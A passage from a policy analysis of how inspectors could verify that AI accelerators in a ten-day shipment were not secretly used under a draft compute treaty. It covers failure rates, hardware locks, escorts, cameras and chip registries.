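Some chips will be dead on arrival. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs in which operators replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, one or two of the 10,000 would fail in ten days, and vibration in the trucks could add more. A dead chip cannot sign anything, so a holder might destroy a chip after using it to hide that use. The draft treaty's rule that broken chips count as functional stops the holder from removing them from the inventory, but it does not show whether they ran.

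Flat batteries could be more expensive if they permanently disabled the chips. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes a tamper-responsive enclosure for each accelerator that does this when it detects a breach or loses battery power. If one battery in a thousand ran down in transit, the owner of this shipment would lose ten accelerators, worth $250,000 at the price assumed earlier for an H100. Petrie and colleagues include a tolerable rate of false alarms among their design goals, and note that self-destruction may be unnecessary where inspectors can detect misuse later, as they can here. Erasing a key instead would make the chip fail the test without destroying it.

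The log can usually show that a start at customs was only a diagnostic. Lost or corrupted logs are harder to resolve, because a holder who runs 17 Rubins and then corrupts their logs would look much like an honest owner whose chips have unreliable memory.

The two sides could settle most of these cases without deciding whether anybody cheated, by counting every doubtful chip as having done the most work it could have.

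- If the holder declared a start and the chip's records agree, the inspectors charge the recorded time.
- If a chip is dead or its record is missing, they charge it with the whole ten days at an agreed rate, keep it in quarantine and examine it.
- If there is direct evidence of undeclared use, such as an unexplained burnt fuse or a rise in the usage total, they examine many more chips and report the case to the other parties.

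Ten H100s with missing records would count as having performed 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about a third of the draft treaty's monitoring threshold. The inspectors could release the other 9,990 chips and add that amount to the state's total for the year. Ten Rubins would count as having performed 6.0 × 10²² FLOP, six times the threshold, so the shipment would stay under investigation. The rule treats a crate flooded by accident the same as one soaked deliberately, which is unfair to an honest owner. Avellar and Grunewald suggest lending owners spare chips from a reserve during inspections, which would reduce the burden on them.

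Automatically triggering a wider inspection at the nineteenth failure would also help. If the innocent failure rate is one in a thousand, fewer than 1% of honest shipments of this size would have more than 18 failures. This limit is not sufficient by itself, because 18 Rubins could perform 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP in ten days, slightly more than the draft treaty permits for post-training.

Both rules depend on knowing the innocent failure rate. The two sides could measure it with trial shipments that inspectors escort all the way, so that any alarm must be false. One trial with 10,000 chips would give only a rough estimate, since a true average of ten failures could easily produce seven or thirteen. The sides should also test whether different checks fail independently, because if they do, even a single chip that fails two checks deserves close attention.

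### Should the chips do most of the work?

Researchers disagree about how much a verifier should rely on evidence from the chips. Petrie argues that physical attacks might need expensive equipment and would be hard to apply reliably to thousands of chips. In 2024 he thought that a sturdier hardware lock could follow his firmware version in two to four years. Petrie and colleagues are more ambitious and want the mechanism to replace the trusted third party that rival states lack.

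They point out that secure enclosures have protected cryptographic processors for more than 20 years, and that IBM and a company called Private Machines sell devices with the highest American security rating for such hardware. An accelerator gives off much more heat, but they think engineers can probably adapt the enclosures. They do not know whether a state could defeat the best existing enclosures, or what it would cost per device. They recommend random inspections for greater assurance.

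Later work on the same design, known as flexHEG, keeps some of these reservations. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that early versions may have to compromise on security. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) still expects states to track the chip supply chain, manage their stocks of older chips, and use intelligence agencies to look for violations.

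Scher and colleagues would start with inspectors who have continuing physical access to the chips, and they describe research on AI verification as being at an early stage. Scher and Thiergart find that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed need years of development, and that physical access can often substitute for them. Both groups still think the technology is promising. Scher and colleagues expect mature mechanisms to allow confident remote monitoring. They think engineers could retrofit existing chips within one to two years of having a secure design, if the chips are already being tracked.

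Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing, and the rest is about whether a state could find an attack that works cheaply on hundreds of chips. Neither side can settle this by argument, because nobody has built the purpose-made chip and let well-funded attackers try to break it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) says that firmware locks are not meant to be perfectly secure, but would reduce the expected number of working smuggled chips and complement inspections. This may be good enough for export controls, where every disabled chip is a gain, but it is less reassuring under a treaty if 17 unlocked Rubins are enough for a violation. The paper also suggests that a chip could deactivate itself when it detects sustained unexpected movement. That would suit a shipment well, but the motion sensor would need power and would have to work inside a crate that the holder controls.

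Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification to avoid depending on any one kind of evidence. Each layer could verify compliance alone if fully implemented. They expect the layers based on chips and monitoring devices to remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress, but whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner.

During a shipment, every remaining layer except the chips themselves depends on people. Drivers, guards and technicians would know about a six-day stop at a powered building, and inspectors could interview them separately about the route. Baker and colleagues caution that the value of interviews depends on how well accomplices can lie, and a government can choose loyal drivers.

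Existing proposals also include human inspection more often than checks by the chip. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors, four include verification by the chip, and three include firmware licences. These counts reflect the designers' preferences and don't show which methods work. But for a transfer in the next few years, physical access is the better choice because the alternative relies on chips that do not exist.

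### What escorts and observers would add

An escort can watch the crates during the ten days in transit, when inspectors at the two sites cannot. The escort needs no access to the holder's software or models and only has to establish that the crates stayed shut and had no power.

If a truck carries 50 servers, which is a guess, the shipment needs 25 trucks. Two inspectors per truck, taking turns to sleep, would spend 500 working days in total on the journey. If the trucks stayed together, a smaller team could follow the convoy in its own vehicles. If the state objected to foreign inspectors on some roads, they could wait at agreed points and check the seals as the trucks passed.

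These checks are useful even at intervals. If inspectors saw every crate once a day, the holder would have less than 24 hours to unpack, run and repack the chips. If the holder had a prepared building and needed only twelve hours for unpacking and repacking, it could still get 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP from 10,000 H100s in the other twelve. But it would have to handle 1,250 servers and defeat their seals within one day, which is much harder than doing so within ten.

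Cameras are cheaper than people for watching chips in long storage. Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing each camera in view of another, which would record any attempt to tamper with it. They also describe a system from nuclear inspections that combines cameras with laser scanners to detect movement around guarded items. Scher and colleagues cite International Atomic Energy Agency figures showing that nuclear facilities already have more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals in place.

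Inspectors could also ask for chips during storage, which would give them a reading partway through the interval. Avellar and Grunewald propose random return requests for exported chips, in which an owner has perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send the requested chips to an embassy or similar office. A holder who was secretly using one of those chips would have to take it out of service, restore its records and deliver it in time. With today's accelerators, a prepared holder could probably do that, so the request would mainly prove that the chip was nearby. A purpose-built chip would still have a burnt fuse showing that it had been used.

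Paper records can help the inspectors decide whom to interview and which stops to investigate. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a registry of each chip's owner, transfers, location and declared use, and warns that such a system risks becoming symbolic without regular and credible checks. For a domestic transfer, the state might control everyone who signs the papers, so an observer should copy each entry as soon as it is made and keep the copies separately.

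Purpose-built chips would reduce the need for an escort on the road, but observers would still have to watch the chips being powered off at departure and control their first start on arrival.
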